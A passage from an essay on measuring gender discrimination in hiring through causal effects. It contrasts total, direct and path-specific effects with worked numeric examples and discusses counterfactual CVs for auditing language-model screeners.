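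Suppose the company adds 11 points to every woman's score. The total effect of gender becomes 0, so an audit based on total effects would find no influence. But a woman now scores 11 points more than a man with the same record, and the court is asking about this difference. If the company used the model in a country where men and women had the same experience and pay, the total effect there would be $+11$. A judge would have to know about the bonus to decide whether it is lawful.

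The same choice arises when a language model reads the application. Matton and colleagues measured the effect the court asks about when they swapped the genders of two candidates for a nursing job, whereas the CVs of Toker and colleagues give total effects. The program behind those CVs could also produce path-specific effects by having GPT-4o write a man's CV with the education he would have had as a woman and everything else unchanged. An employer who considers experience a fair criterion but distrusts differences in education could then measure the influence of education separately.

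### Is the dependence on mediators a defect?

The argument for total effects was that direct effects are unstable, and the Berkeley data show how much they can change. But in a discrimination case, the analyst doesn't choose the mediators freely. If the law lets an employer consider experience and nothing else that differs between men and women, the relevant effect is the one with experience held fixed, which is $-3$ in the hiring example without the bonus. Like the effect of age with hair held fixed, it is the same in every more detailed version of the model, because the law determines which mediator to hold fixed.

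Cases are harder when the legal question depends on why a mediator has its value. Suppose women have two years less experience because they lose one year to parental leave and another because earlier employers turned them down. An auditor who objects to passing on earlier discrimination must now split the path through experience by cause. Each year is worth 4 points, 2 directly and 2 through salary. The objectionable effect therefore changes from $-3$ to $-7$, although the hiring model hasn't changed and the total effect is still $-11$. It might change again if the auditor also considered why women take more parental leave than men.

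Finer mediators can therefore shift influence between permitted and forbidden paths. Here the shift comes from something the auditor has learned about the lost year that matters to the complaint, and a measure that stayed the same would not reflect it. Inserting a copy of the feature, by contrast, changes the direct effect without telling us anything new.

The copy is a bigger problem for the court's phrase "everything else." An employer who discriminates by gender has to learn an applicant's gender from something, such as a first name or a voice. If we held the employer's impression of the applicant's gender fixed along with the rest, we would never find discrimination. The phrase works in practice because judges take it to mean the applicant's record and qualifications. An auditor who turns it into a calculation has to list exactly what is held fixed and decide whether a first name belongs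 on the list.
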